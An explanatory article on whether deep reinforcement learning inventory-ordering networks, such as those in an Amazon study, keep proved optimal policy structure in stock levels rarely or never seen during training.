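# Whether deep reinforcement learning policies keep known optimal structure outside the states seen in training

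## Optimal policies, their known structure and the states seen in training

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions, such as how much of a product to order each morning, by adjusting the network so that its decisions earn more reward. For some problems, mathematicians have proved what the best decisions look like even where nobody can compute them. For example, a shop with more stock should order the same amount or less. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, trained ordering networks at Amazon that earned more than two standard ordering rules but, at some stock levels, ordered more when there was more stock. How far do trained networks keep proved structure in situations absent from their training, and when does it matter if they do not?

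### Policies, returns and values

The Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of repeated decisions. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, list its six parts: states, actions, rewards, transitions, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor. For a shop that sells one product, the state could be the number of units on the shelf in the morning, and the action the number of units to order. The reward is the day's takings minus the costs of ordering, storage and disappointed customers. Demand is random, so the same order on the same stock can lead to different stocks the next morning, and the transition function gives the probability of each. The starting distribution covers the possible opening stocks. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes a dollar tomorrow count for slightly less than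 a dollar today. "Markov" means that the probabilities for tomorrow depend only on today's state and action, not on earlier days.

A policy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. The word "every" matters: the shop's policy includes an order for a morning with 500 units on the shelf, whether or not such a morning ever comes. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return that any policy can achieve. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. Its companion Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For an optimal policy the two satisfy the Bellman equation,

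V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

with R(s, a) the immediate reward, s′ the next state and E an average over chance.

With one product and a few hundred stock levels, a computer can solve this equation by filling in a table. Delivery delays can make the table too large. If orders take seven days to arrive, the state must include the stock on hand and six outstanding orders, and with a hundred possible levels for each, there are 10¹⁴ states. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many simulated or recorded runs to raise the return. The network then produces an order for any state, including states absent from those runs.

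### The base-stock rule

Suppose that deliveries arrive before the shop opens, every unit costs the same to order, and customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery. A base-stock policy is then optimal, meaning that the shop orders enough to bring its stock up to a fixed level and orders nothing if it already holds that much or more. If the level is 100, a shop holding s units orders q(s) = max(100 − s, 0). Each extra unit in stock reduces the order by one until the order reaches zero, so the shop orders 60 units when it holds 40, 59 when it holds 41, and none when it holds 100 or more.

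The level depends on the costs. When customers leave instead of waiting, a base-stock policy is still optimal as long as delivery is immediate, and Maggiar and colleagues give a formula for its level. The probability that the level covers the day's demand should equal cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ), where cᵤ is the cost of being one unit short and cₒ is the cost of having one unit left over. If a shortage costs nine times as much as a leftover, the shop should stock enough to cover demand on nine days out of ten. Different costs might change the level from 100 to 80 or 130, but the order would still fall by one unit for each extra unit in stock until stock reached the level, and stay at zero beyond it. This shape is useful for checking a trained network because the checker needs to know the model's assumptions but not the optimal policy.

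### How to prove a shape without computing the policy

The proofs rest on a comparison between neighbouring states. Suppose that the gain from ordering one more unit never rises as stock rises:

Q(s + 1, a + 1) − Q(s + 1, a) ≤ Q(s, a + 1) − Q(s, a).

Mathematicians call this property decreasing differences. Suppose the largest best order at a stock of 40 is 60. Any larger order does worse than 60 at that stock, and by the inequality it does worse by at least as much at a stock of 41. So no order above 60 can be best at 41. The same argument applies at each stock level, so the largest best order never rises as stock rises. This is Topkis's theorem, named after the operations researcher Donald Topkis. *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives the reverse case, in which increasing differences, also called supermodularity, guarantee a best action that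 rises with the state.

In the shop, new and old units are interchangeable once the delivery arrives, so apart from the purchase price c per unit, only the total s + a matters. Therefore Q(s, a) = G(s + a) − ca for some function G. If G is concave, each further unit adds less than the one before, so the gain from ordering one more unit shrinks as s grows, and Q has decreasing differences.

What remains is to show that G is concave, although G contains the value of all future days, which nobody has computed. The lecture notes *Inventory Management* do it by working backwards from the last day. They minimise costs, and the same argument in terms of rewards runs as follows. Write W for the day's random demand, r for the reward (minus the cost of leftovers or shortages) and z for the stock after ordering. With discounting left out, the Bellman equation becomes

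Vₜ(s) = max over a ≥ 0 of [Gₜ(s + a) − ca], where Gₜ(z) = E[r(z − W) + Vₜ₊₁(z − W)].

On the last day there is no future value, and r is concave because the costs of leftovers and of shortages both grow in proportion to their size. An average of concave functions is concave, so G is concave on the last day. G(z) − cz therefore rises until z reaches some level σ and then falls. The shop should follow the base-stock rule, ordering up to σ if its stock is below σ and ordering nothing otherwise.

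Below σ, an extra unit on the shelf saves the shop from buying one, so V is a straight line with slope c. Above σ, V has the same slope as G, which is c or less there. The slope of V never rises, so V is concave, and the same argument applies to each earlier day. The argument doesn't use the numerical value of σ. Smith and McCardle (2002), in *Structural Properties*, turned this style of argument into general theorems about which properties the backward step preserves, including monotonicity, concavity and supermodularity, which others had until then proved model by model.

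### Lost sales and delivery delays

The base-stock rule is no longer optimal in the realistic case where orders take several days to arrive and customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere. Samuel Karlin and Herbert Scarf showed in 1958 that a base-stock rule remains optimal with a delay if customers wait, but that no such simple rule is optimal if they leave. The standard base-stock policy performed badly when customers left in the numerical tests in *Old and New Methods for Lost-Sales Inventory Systems* (Zipkin, 2008).

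Some structure survives all the same. Let the delay be L days, let y⁰ be the stock on hand, and let yⁱ be the units due in i days, so that yᴸ⁻¹ is yesterday's order. Thomas Morton in 1969, and then Zipkin (2008), in *On the Structure of Lost-Sales Inventory Models*, by an easier route, established bounds on how strongly the optimal order q responds to each of these. In the form that Maggiar and colleagues use, they are

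−1 ≤ ∂q/∂yᴸ⁻¹ ≤ … ≤ ∂q/∂y¹ ≤ ∂q/∂y⁰ ≤ 0.

One extra unit, on the shelf or on its way, reduces the optimal order by between zero and one unit, and the reduction is larger for recently ordered units. This is because sales are lost when stock runs out. A unit on the shelf today may go to a customer who would otherwise have left for good, and then it doesn't change how much stock remains when today's order arrives. A unit ordered yesterday arrives only a day before today's order, so it is a close substitute for a unit ordered today. If customers waited instead of leaving, all demand would eventually be met from the same total stock, and each extra unit would reduce the optimal order by exactly one unit, wherever it was.

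In an illustrative case with a delay of two days and an optimal order of 50, ten extra units in yesterday's order might reduce today's order to 43, and ten extra units on the shelf might reduce it to 47. The bounds rule out an order that rises to 52, an order that falls to 38, and a larger cut for units on the shelf than for units on the way. A trained network can satisfy one of these bounds and violate another.

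Zipkin's route goes through a property with the awkward name of L-natural-convexity, written L♮. Chen (2017), in *L♮-convexity and its applications in operations*, surveys it. For costs, the counterpart of supermodularity is submodularity, which for two variables means that raising one never makes an increase in the other more expensive. A cost function f(x) of several variables is L♮-convex if f(x − ξe), where e is a vector of ones, is submodular in x and ξ together. Two consequences do the work:

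- If the shop chooses its best action in an L♮-convex problem, the resulting cost is again L♮-convex, so the property passes backwards through the Bellman equation just as concavity did.
- The best action rises with each variable of the state, but by no more than ω when all of them rise by ω.

The whole chain of inequalities can be derived by describing the pipeline with running totals that start from the newest order: yesterday's order alone, then the last two orders, and so on up to everything on order plus everything on the shelf. The action is taken to be the negative of the order, −q, which rises with each total. An extra unit on the shelf raises only the last total, whereas an extra unit in yesterday's order raises all of them, so yesterday's order has the largest effect. That effect never exceeds one unit, because raising every total by one raises −q by at most one.

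The method improved considerably on older ones. A similar chain holds for perishable goods, where the freshest stock has the greatest effect on the order. Chen recalls that the original proof of the main theorem for these goods took 17 steps and a complicated induction.

### Threshold and switch-type policies

Many problems offer a choice between a few actions rather than a quantity to order. A threshold policy changes action once, when a state variable crosses a fixed level. Roy, Karandikar and colleagues (2018), in *A Structure-aware Online Learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a threshold policy is optimal in a process that can represent a waiting line. With i customers waiting, the operator either accepts a newcomer and earns a fixed reward r, or refuses and earns nothing. They show that V(i + 1) − V(i), the change in value from one more person in line, never rises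 with i. Accepting is worthwhile only while r + V(i + 1) exceeds V(i), so once refusal is the better choice, it remains so for every longer line. If the threshold is seven, the operator accepts with up to six waiting and refuses with seven or more.

Under this policy, a line that starts empty never grows past seven. The theorem also gives the right action for a line of twenty, but a network that has learned to refuse arrivals at seven may never be trained on a line that long.

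With two or more state variables, the single threshold becomes a curve. A switch-type policy that chooses a component keeps choosing it when that component's own state variables increase. For example, if a server with two queues works on the first when it has five customers and the second has three, it also works on the first when the first has six and the second still has three. The states in which the server picks the first queue then lie on one side of a boundary, the switching curve. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) treats monotone, threshold and switching rules as restrictions on such boundaries, which are points in the case of simple thresholds.

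A structural violation is a state, or a pair of states, at which a learned policy breaks a property of this kind. If the base-stock level is 100, a policy that orders five units with 120 in stock violates the base-stock structure at that single state. A violation of the queueing rule involves two states, because serving the second queue at (6, 3) is wrong only if the policy serves the first at (5, 3).

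### What the theorems assume, and what they leave open

Small changes to the model change the optimal shape:

| What happens to unmet demand | Delivery | Charge per order | Optimal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers wait | Immediate | None | Base-stock |
| Customers wait | After a fixed delay | None | Base-stock, applied to stock plus outstanding orders |
| Customers leave | Immediate | None | Base-stock, by a separate proof |
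| Customers leave | After a fixed delay | None | No base-stock rule; the Morton–Zipkin bounds hold |
| Customers wait | Immediate | Fixed sum | Nothing until stock drops below a lower level, then up to a higher one |

The last row shows how a correct policy can look faulty. *Inventory Management* proves that row's result with a relaxed form of convexity. Suppose the lower level is 60 and the upper level is 100. With 59 units on the shelf the shop orders 41, and with 60 it orders nothing, so one extra unit cuts the order by 41. That drop grossly violates the bounds in the fourth row, but it is optimal when every order carries a delivery charge. A test of a network against theory therefore has to use the theorem for that network's own environment. The choice matters in retail because the convenient assumption that customers wait for out-of-stock products is a poor one. Maggiar and colleagues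 cite research in which only about 17% of customers would put off a purchase when the product was out of stock.

Many of these theorems guarantee only that some optimal policy has the structure, not that all of them do. *Examples of monotonicity*, from the same set of notes, states that for a transmission queue "there is an optimal strategy" that increases with the length of the queue. In Chen's version of Topkis's theorem, the best actions in each state include a largest and a smallest, and each of these two moves monotonically with the state. An optimal policy that takes the largest in one state and the smallest in the next is not guaranteed to be monotone.

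For example, suppose delivery is immediate, demand is 100 units with probability 0.9 and 110 with probability 0.1, and each unit short costs 9 while each unit left over costs 1. Each unit stocked above 100, up to 110, then adds an expected leftover cost of 0.9 and saves an expected shortage cost of 0.9, so every stock level from 100 to 110 is optimal. A policy that orders 60 units when stock is 40, and 69 when stock is 41, is therefore optimal in both states even though it orders more when there is more stock. If each state has only one best action, every policy that is optimal in all states must have the structure given by the theorem. Where several actions tie for best, one cannot tell from a policy's shape whether an action is a mistake or a harmless choice, and has to compare the actions' values.

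### Visited, unvisited and unreachable states

A theorem about structure usually covers the entire state space, but training covers only part of it. How much depends on the starting states, the rules of the environment and the policy. Suppose the shop starts each training run with an empty shelf, at least 20 customers come every day, and the simulator rejects any order that would take the stock above 200. A policy that restocks to 100 units then begins every morning with between 0 and 80 units, and these are its visited states. A morning stock of 150 is reachable but unvisited, because the policy could have had that many by ordering more the day before. No sequence of orders leads to a morning stock of 300, so that state is unreachable from the training starts. It may still occur in a real shop, for example when another branch closes and sends over its stock.

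Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy, not necessarily the trained one, has a non-zero probability of meeting it in training. To describe how the trained policy itself behaves, they use the on-policy distribution, also known as the visitation distribution, which is the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. A reachable state can have a share of zero. Their examples of unreachable states come from Four Rooms, a simulated building whose doorways stay fixed for the length of a run, so the agent cannot enter a floor plan that was not in the training set.

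In practice, visited states are hard to separate from merely reachable ones. Policies change during training, and many algorithms occasionally take random actions to explore, so the shop may have had 150 units on a few mornings early in training and never again. It is best to call a state "visited" only if it occurred often enough to influence the learned policy. This definition has to be looser when states contain more information. The networks of Maggiar and colleagues take in the last 32 periods of demand together with prices and costs. That combination hardly ever repeats exactly, so a visited state here means one in a region where training data are dense.

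Designers can move states from one class to another by choosing where training runs start. Starting some runs with 300 units in stock makes that stock level reachable, and starting enough runs there makes it visited. Maggiar and colleagues drew their opening stocks at random for this purpose, because runs that start with no stock rarely if ever produce a large overstock, which gives a network little chance to learn how to handle one. Coverage is how much of the state space the training data include.

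For the base-stock rule, poor coverage mainly affects the flat part, where stock is above 100 and the optimal order is zero. A shop that starts with an empty shelf and follows the rule never has that much stock in the morning, so the orders its policy would place there don't affect its return. The sloping part, where the order falls by one unit for each extra unit of stock, lies mostly among the visited states. A network that orders five units at a stock of 120 may therefore have no other fault. Overfitting is a different failure, in which the network fits accidents of the demand histories in its training sample. It can make the network's orders worse under new demand even at a stock of 40, in the middle of the visited range.

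## Inventory policies compared with theory

The Amazon networks that ordered more when there was more stock came from a study by Maggiar and colleagues comparing learned policies with theory. The study used five classical inventory problems: instant delivery, delayed delivery, perishable goods, a choice of two suppliers, and returns to the supplier. Theory gives the whole optimal policy for some versions of these problems, and only bounds on how the order responds to stock for others. The researchers trained a network on each problem to maximize reward alone, compared its reward with that of standard rules, and then fed it chosen stock levels to see how its orders varied.

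### The design of the Amazon study

The researchers simulated 40,000 products, drawing each one's price, costs and average demand at random. Demand ranged from almost perfectly steady to so erratic that its standard deviation equalled its mean. Each product had a single demand history, because a real retailer has only one history per product. Many earlier studies made the task easier by replaying many demand histories for one product, or by giving the network the parameters of the demand distribution. Here one network has to learn a policy that works for all products, and its only information about a product's demand is that product's history.

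The small network uses five convolutional layers to condense the last 32 periods of demand into a short summary. Two 32-unit layers then combine this summary with the price, costs and stock to produce an order.

The training method, DirectBackprop, relies on a shop's orders not changing what customers want. A simulator can therefore replay recorded demand against any policy and calculate the results. With demand fixed, each order determines the next morning's stock, which the network uses to choose the next order, until the last period. The total reward is then a function of the network's weights, so a computer can differentiate it and adjust the weights to raise it. Dhruv Madeka and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and it did well in experiments at Amazon. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) use it under another name in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable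 Policy Optimization*. They see its advantage over general-purpose algorithms as not having to try out randomised policies repeatedly.

Suppose a shop buys a product for $4 and sells it for $10, with a $2 penalty for each customer it can't serve and a $1 charge for each unit left over. On a day when the shop runs out, one more unit would have brought in 10 − 4 + 2 = $8. On a day with leftovers, one more unit costs only $1, because the shop can order one fewer the next day. The derivatives therefore push the order up eight times as strongly after a shortage as they push it down after leftovers, and the two effects balance when the stock covers demand on eight days out of nine. The formula cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ) gives the same level, although the network isn't given the formula.

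These derivatives exist only for the states that the runs visit. Orders at other stock levels change only as a side effect, because all states share the same weights.

Training used the same settings for every problem, with runs of 100 periods that began with random stocks and 1,000 passes through the products. For instant delivery, the researchers drew a new opening stock on each pass, between zero and twice the last observed demand. For the final test, they simulated 100,000 new products over 520 periods, started each one with no stock, and ignored the first 20 periods. The reported rewards therefore measure performance in steady operation and give almost no evidence of how a policy would deal with an unusual stock level.

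### Instant delivery

When delivery is instant, the base-stock rule is optimal, so the best possible reward can be computed. The network earned an average of 4,548.95 per period, 0.41% less than an optimal policy that knows each product's demand distribution. A fairer comparison is with a policy that has the same 32 past demands as the network, fits a gamma distribution to them (the family that generated them) and applies the base-stock formula. That policy earned the same average reward as the network.

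Maggiar and colleagues took three random products, held the demand history and costs fixed, and varied the stock on hand. The policy's orders fell along almost perfectly straight lines with a slope of −1, which matches the theory. Training on as few as three products was enough to produce what looked like a base-stock policy, but one that ordered the wrong amounts. This is probably because the same slope is right for every product, whereas the right base-stock level depends on each product's costs and demand. When the network was trained on all 40,000 products, its levels for 1,000 random products were close to optimal, though less close where demand was erratic.

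### Delivery delays and contour plots

When deliveries take time and customers don't wait, no simple optimal policy is available, so the study compared the network with two rules of thumb. The plain base-stock rule depends only on the total stock on hand and on order. The vector base-stock rule also caps the most recent orders, and sets today's order at the largest amount that every cap allows. Suppose the delay is two periods and the caps are 100 for today's order, 180 for today's and yesterday's orders together, and 250 for those two plus the stock on hand. With 60 units on hand and yesterday's order of 110 due tomorrow, the caps leave room for 100, 70 and 80 units, so the shop orders 70. Morton proved in 1969 that the optimal order never exceeds what this rule allows.

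Both rules use the true demand distribution, which the network has to infer. It still earned more than either of them at every delay, and its lead grew with the delay:

| Delay in periods | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the vector base-stock rule | 0.29% | 0.91% | 1.59% | 2.19% | 3.00% | 3.79% |
| Lead over the plain base-stock rule | 0.79% | 1.71% | 2.66% | 3.53% | 4.61% | 5.68% |

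Beating rules of thumb doesn't make a policy optimal, so the researchers then examined the policy's shape. With a delivery delay of two periods, the stock consists of the units on hand, y⁰, and the units due in the next period, y¹. For one product, they fixed the demand history, fed the network a grid of values for y⁰ and y¹, and drew contour lines through the points where it ordered the same amount.

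The Morton–Zipkin bounds restrict how such a map can look. Along a line of equal order q,

dy¹/dy⁰ = −(∂q/∂y⁰)/(∂q/∂y¹).

By the bounds, both derivatives on the right are negative or zero, and the one for y⁰ is no larger in magnitude than the other. With y⁰ on the horizontal axis, the lines must therefore slope downward at 45 degrees or less. The plain base-stock rule gives exactly 45 degrees because it counts units on the shelf and units on the way equally. A steeper line means the order reacts more strongly to units on the shelf than to units on the way, which breaks one of the bounds. A line that slopes upward means the two derivatives have opposite signs, so an extra unit of one kind makes the network order more. Lines for orders of 50 and 60 units must also be at least ten units of stock apart along either axis, since otherwise one extra unit would cut the order by more than one.

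The orders in the network's map stayed roughly within the limits of the vector base-stock rule, and the map's overall shape resembled that of an optimal policy that Maggiar and Ali Sadighian plotted in 2017 using dynamic programming, an exact method that works backwards. But in parts of the map the order rose with stock, which violates those limits. Maps for other products had similar faults.

Maggiar and colleagues then marked on the map the states that this product had passed through in the test run. These states clustered in one region. Their explanation is that training concentrates on that region and gives the network little information about the rest, where good decisions hardly affect its reward. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect, because the marks come from the test, which began with empty shelves, and not from training, which began with random stocks. The study doesn't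 give the range of starting stocks for this problem, so a reader can't tell how far from the cluster the training runs reached. Most training states probably lay in the same region, because the opening stock affects only the first few of the 100 periods.

A delay of five periods needs five stock variables, too many for a flat map, so the researchers again varied y⁰ and y¹ and set the other three to zero. Faults were more frequent in these slices, largely because the three zeros describe a shop that has placed no order in any of the last three periods. A shop in steady trade orders nearly every period to replace what it sells, so it is rarely in that state. The map for a delay of two includes the states a shop visits often. The network for the longer delay has a much larger lead over the vector base-stock rule, so the extra faults don't show that it is worse overall. A slice with normal recent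 orders might have shown fewer faults, but the study doesn't include one.

### Perishable goods and two suppliers

For perishable goods with instant delivery, the researchers varied the shelf life from two to seven periods. An ordinary base-stock rule, which ignores spoilage, does badly when goods expire quickly. The network did 23.14% better than this rule at a shelf life of two periods, but only 0.48% better at five and 0.30% worse at seven. The researchers also compared the network with a stronger benchmark, the best base-stock level for each product, which they found by searching on the test products themselves. The network did between 0.51% and 0.73% worse than this benchmark.

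With a shelf life of two periods, there is one stock variable, the number of units that expire at the end of the current period. In plots for four products, the order fell as this number rose, by less than one unit for each additional expiring unit, as theory requires. With a shelf life of three periods, there are two stock variables, and the maps for some products again contained regions where the order wasn't monotone. So the faults appeared with two or more stock variables, both here and in the problem with delays. With one variable, most of the relevant states lie on a single line, which a plot can show and random starting stocks can easily cover.

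In the next problem, the shop can buy from a cheap, slow supplier, a fast one that charges more, or both. The optimal policy has two stock levels if customers wait for items that are out of stock, the fast supplier delivers at once, and the slow one takes one period. Suppose the levels are 60 and 100. With 30 units in stock, the shop orders 30 from the fast supplier to reach 60 and 40 from the slow one to reach 100. With 80 units, it orders 20 from the slow supplier only. The network came within 0.36% of the optimal reward, and its orders for a few products followed this pattern closely, including the constant slow order when stock is below the lower level.

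When customers leave and both deliveries take longer, the optimal policy is unknown. Maggiar and colleagues fixed the fast delay at two periods and compared the network with a version of the two-level rule. The network did 0.35% worse than the rule when the slow delay was four periods and 1.68% better when it was nine. They also plotted the network's orders for one product in states with nothing on the way, which they call unlikely. As the slow delay grew, the slow order became nearly constant regardless of the stock on hand. This fits a theorem by Linwei Xin and David Goldberg (2018), under which a constant slow order becomes optimal as the slow delay goes to infinity. The result suggests that a network can behave sensibly in rare states too, though a theorem about infinite delays is a loose standard for a delay of nine periods.

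### Returns

The last problem lets the shop return stock for a partial refund. Here too the optimal policy has two levels. If the levels are 100 and 300 units, the shop orders up to 100 when it has fewer than 100, returns units down to 300 when it has more than 300, and does nothing in between. Under steady demand, a shop that starts with no stock never has any excess to return.

The researchers therefore drew the opening stocks for training from a much wider range, between zero and 20 times the product's mean demand. A return could then be needed only in the first period of a run, because the stock never exceeds the upper level afterwards. Even so, plots for a few products showed the correct pattern, with an ordering range, a returning range and a gap between them.

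A state's influence on training depends on how often it occurs and how much the decision made there affects the reward. Only one period in a hundred is a first period, but 1,000 passes through 40,000 products contain 40 million of them. If the upper level were five times mean demand, three quarters of these first periods would begin with too much stock. A stock of 15 times mean demand takes about 15 periods to sell, and the shop pays for storage throughout, so a wrong choice in the first period lowers the reward for many periods afterwards.

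The standard test would not have shown that the network had learned to return stock, because its runs start with no stock and a network that never returned a unit would have earned just as much. The researchers reported no reward for this problem and relied on the plots. Training with a wide range of starting stocks was enough to teach the network the rule, but they didn't train another network starting with no stock, so it is unknown whether it would have learned the rule too.

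### What a few plots can establish

The test set held 100,000 products, but Maggiar and colleagues plotted only a handful for each problem, each at a single moment and with a single demand history. If one product in five had a badly shaped policy, three products chosen at random would all look right about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The straight lines for instant delivery are therefore good evidence about typical products but weak evidence about exceptions. For the problems with faults, the plots show that violations exist, but not how common or large they are. Maggiar and colleagues later define a penalty for violations and retrain networks with it, but they report no violation rate for the original or retrained networks.

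The cause is also uncertain. Maggiar and colleagues write that the visited states "partially" explain the faults, and they name overfitting as another risk. The plots can't separate the two. Separating them would require changing the starting states while keeping the demand data fixed, or vice versa.

### Known demand and inferred demand

The Morton–Zipkin bounds assume that the shop knows the distribution of demand, whereas the network infers it from past sales and missed sales. An order that looks faulty might therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty, although the earlier proofs of the bounds extend to a shop that is still learning, provided that its orders don't affect what it learns about demand. Maggiar and colleagues don't prove the bounds for this case, but they note that structural results often need assumptions about demand.

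For a given demand history, the backward step averages over the next period's demand, using the probabilities conditional on that history. Averaging preserves concavity whatever the probabilities are, so with instant delivery a base-stock rule is still optimal, at a level that now depends on the history. Averaging also preserves L♮-convexity, so the bounds for delayed delivery carry over in the same way.

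The simulation meets this condition because the network receives data on all past demand, including from customers who left with nothing. Many real shops know only their sales. If such a shop sells all of its 50 units, demand may have been 50 or 90, and a larger stock would have revealed which. Ordering more therefore has the added benefit of providing information about demand, and the bounds for known demand no longer automatically apply.

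The network's input covers only the last 32 periods of demand, but yesterday's order also depended on demand from 33 periods ago. A large outstanding order is therefore weak evidence that demand used to be high, which could justify ordering slightly more. With 32 newer observations available, this effect is probably far too small to explain a visible bend in a map.

Inference also creates a coverage problem. In ordinary runs, stock tends to be low after heavy demand. A map that raises the stock while holding a history of heavy demand fixed therefore contains combinations that rarely occur in training, even where each stock level is common by itself. Random opening stocks break this link only at the start of a run.

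### Other learned inventory policies

Few other studies compare the shape of a learned inventory policy with an exact solution. *Iterative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a rule of thumb for comparison instead. Its simulation ran trained supply-chain policies for 100,000 periods and recorded each state and order. Orders fell to zero as stock on hand and on order increased, much as under the rule, but the rate of decrease and the stock level at which ordering stopped differed between models. Most models ordered less consistently at very low and very high stock. The paper attributes this to a lack of experience with such levels, which agrees with the Amazon explanation. The method differs from Amazon's, however, because records from a run mix states that have the same total stock but may differ in other respects. Some of the scatter may be a correct response to those differences.

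*Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (2021) uses a stricter standard of comparison. Its method learns a value function and then uses integer programming to choose each order. No theoretically optimal policy is known for its main test cases, which combine delays, fixed charges per order and lost sales. The paper therefore adds a case with a known optimal order-up-to level of 27 units and plots two learned policies against it, over the states that occurred in testing. Such a plot can confirm that a policy is right in the states it normally reaches, but it leaves out the states where the Amazon maps went wrong.

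A policy can also depart from theory without ordering more at higher stock. Liao, Peng and Rong (2026), in *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge*, trained an unconstrained network to order perishable goods with uncertain delivery times. Their method, which is closely related to reinforcement learning, used recorded data and a cost formula for each order. In their more complex settings, the network's orders responded less to stock than classical theory predicts. If orders fall by only three units when stock rises by ten, the policy is still monotone, but it may order far too much when stock is high. Liao and colleagues link the network's weaker performance to limited data, since a product may offer only a few hundred ordering decisions in a year. This fault can occur in the middle of the range of stock levels seen in training, so widening the range of starting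 stocks may not be enough to fix it.

Studies more often use exact solutions to check a policy's cost than its structure. Alvo and colleagues report near-optimal costs on four problems whose optimum they could compute or bound. *Deep controlled learning of dynamic policies* (van Jaarsveld, 2021) reports the smallest gaps, for single products with known demand, lost sales and delays of two to four periods. Its method picks a few thousand states, simulates the possible orders in each one against the same random demands, and trains a network to imitate the best order. On twelve problems, the resulting policies cost between 0.0003% and 0.03% more than the optimum. Policies from A3C, a general-purpose algorithm that Joren Gijsbrechts and colleagues had applied to six of these problems, cost 3.0% to 6.7% more than the optimum. Van Jaarsveld writes that Nathalie Vanvuchelen and colleagues (2020)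 found that networks for ordering several products together had a structure resembling that of the optimal policy.

van Jaarsveld takes the tiny cost gaps as a sign that the networks captured the structure of the optimal policy well enough to match its performance. That is reasonable for the states that matter to the average cost, but the average gives very little weight to the rest. A mistake that costs $10 in a state visited once in ten million periods adds one millionth of a dollar per period. If the optimal cost is $5 per period, a gap of 0.0003% leaves room for 15 such mistakes. The paper contains no plots of the policies, so these nearly optimal networks may or may not be monotone at stock levels they almost never reach.

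## What maximising reward leaves undetermined

States that never occur have no weight in an average cost, so training can reach the best possible return with a policy that violates the theory in those states. A shop small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens and how much the violation can add to the cost later.

### Two policies with the same return

Demand is 0, 1, 2 or 3 units a day with equal probability, customers wait if the shelf is empty, and orders arrive the next morning. Each unit left over at night costs $1, each waiting customer costs $9, and the purchase price is small enough to ignore. The stock and the order together have to cover two days of demand. Demand over two days is at most 4 units with probability 13/16 and at most 5 with probability 15/16. By the formula for the base-stock level, the shop should cover this demand with probability at least 9/10, so the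 optimal rule is to order up to 5 units.

Policy A follows this rule at every stock level. Policy B agrees with A up to a stock of 10 but orders 4 units at any stock above 10. B is not monotone, because it orders nothing at 10 and 4 units at 11.

Every training run starts with between 0 and 5 units in stock. The shop restocks to 5 each day and sells at most 3, so it has between 2 and 5 units every morning after the first. A and B therefore place the same orders throughout every training run and earn the same returns.

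Now suppose the shop starts with 12 units. Under A, it orders nothing and sells down to 5 or fewer in about five days. Under B, it orders 4 units a day and sells at most 3, so its stock grows by at least 1 unit a day and never returns to the normal range. Its stock grows by 2.5 units a day on average and reaches about 260 units after 100 days. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cost is about $290 under A and $25,800 under B.

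### The return as a sum over visited states

Let ρ be the distribution of starting states. The discounted visitation distribution of a policy is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s),

the share of time that the policy spends in state s, with later days counting for less. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If π(s) is the policy's action in state s, the expected return is

V(ρ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) R(s, π(s)).

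Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, write the training objective in this form, with costs in place of rewards. If the shop's opening stocks are spread evenly over 0 to 5 and γ is 0.99, both policies spend about 24.9% of their discounted time at each stock from 2 to 5, and about 0.17% at each of 0 and 1. Higher stocks have zero weight, so what the shop would earn or lose at a stock of 12 does not affect the sum.

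### The performance difference lemma

An order affects later states as well as today's reward, so comparing two policies takes one more step. The advantage of an action under policy A is Qᴬ(s, a) − Vᴬ(s), the gain or loss from taking that action once and following A afterwards. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what is now known as the performance difference lemma. For any two policies A and B,

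Vᴮ(ρ) − Vᴬ(ρ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ dᴮ(s) [Qᴬ(s, B(s)) − Vᴬ(s)],

where B(s) is the action that B takes in state s.

The proof uses the amount rₜ + γVᴬ(sₜ₊₁) − Vᴬ(sₜ) from each day of a run under B. In the discounted sum of these amounts, each day's γVᴬ(sₜ₊₁) cancels the next day's −Vᴬ term. This leaves the return of the run minus Vᴬ(s₀), the value of starting in the same state and following A. Averaged over chance, each daily amount equals the advantage of the action B took that day, so grouping the days by state gives the lemma.

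In the shop, B only visits stock levels between 0 and 5 when it begins from the training starts. Its orders there are the same as A's, so they have an advantage of zero and the whole difference between the two policies is zero. From a start of 12, B's stock never falls below 12. Ordering 4 units once at a stock of 12 and following A afterwards adds roughly $25 in storage costs. B makes this mistake every day, and it costs more at higher stocks.

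The lemma weights each state by how often B, the policy whose actions are being judged, visits it. Changing a policy's actions only in states it never enters therefore cannot change its return, however bad the new actions are.

### Optimal from the starting states or in every state

There is always a single policy that is optimal from every state, and the structural theorems describe policies of this kind. Minimising the training cost is a weaker requirement. Bhandari and Russo prove that a policy does this if and only if it is optimal from almost every starting state, meaning all except a set with probability zero. The two requirements coincide if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. In the shop, only stocks from 0 to 5 have a positive probability, and B is optimal from each of them, so B minimises the training cost.

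*Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, 2021) uses the same fact to turn optimality in every state into a single objective, a weighted sum of the values of all states. Any weights will do as long as none is zero. Lan suggests weighting each state by how often the optimal policy visits it in the long run, because this simplifies the proofs. In the shop, however, those weights would be zero everywhere except from 2 to 5, so B would again maximise the objective.

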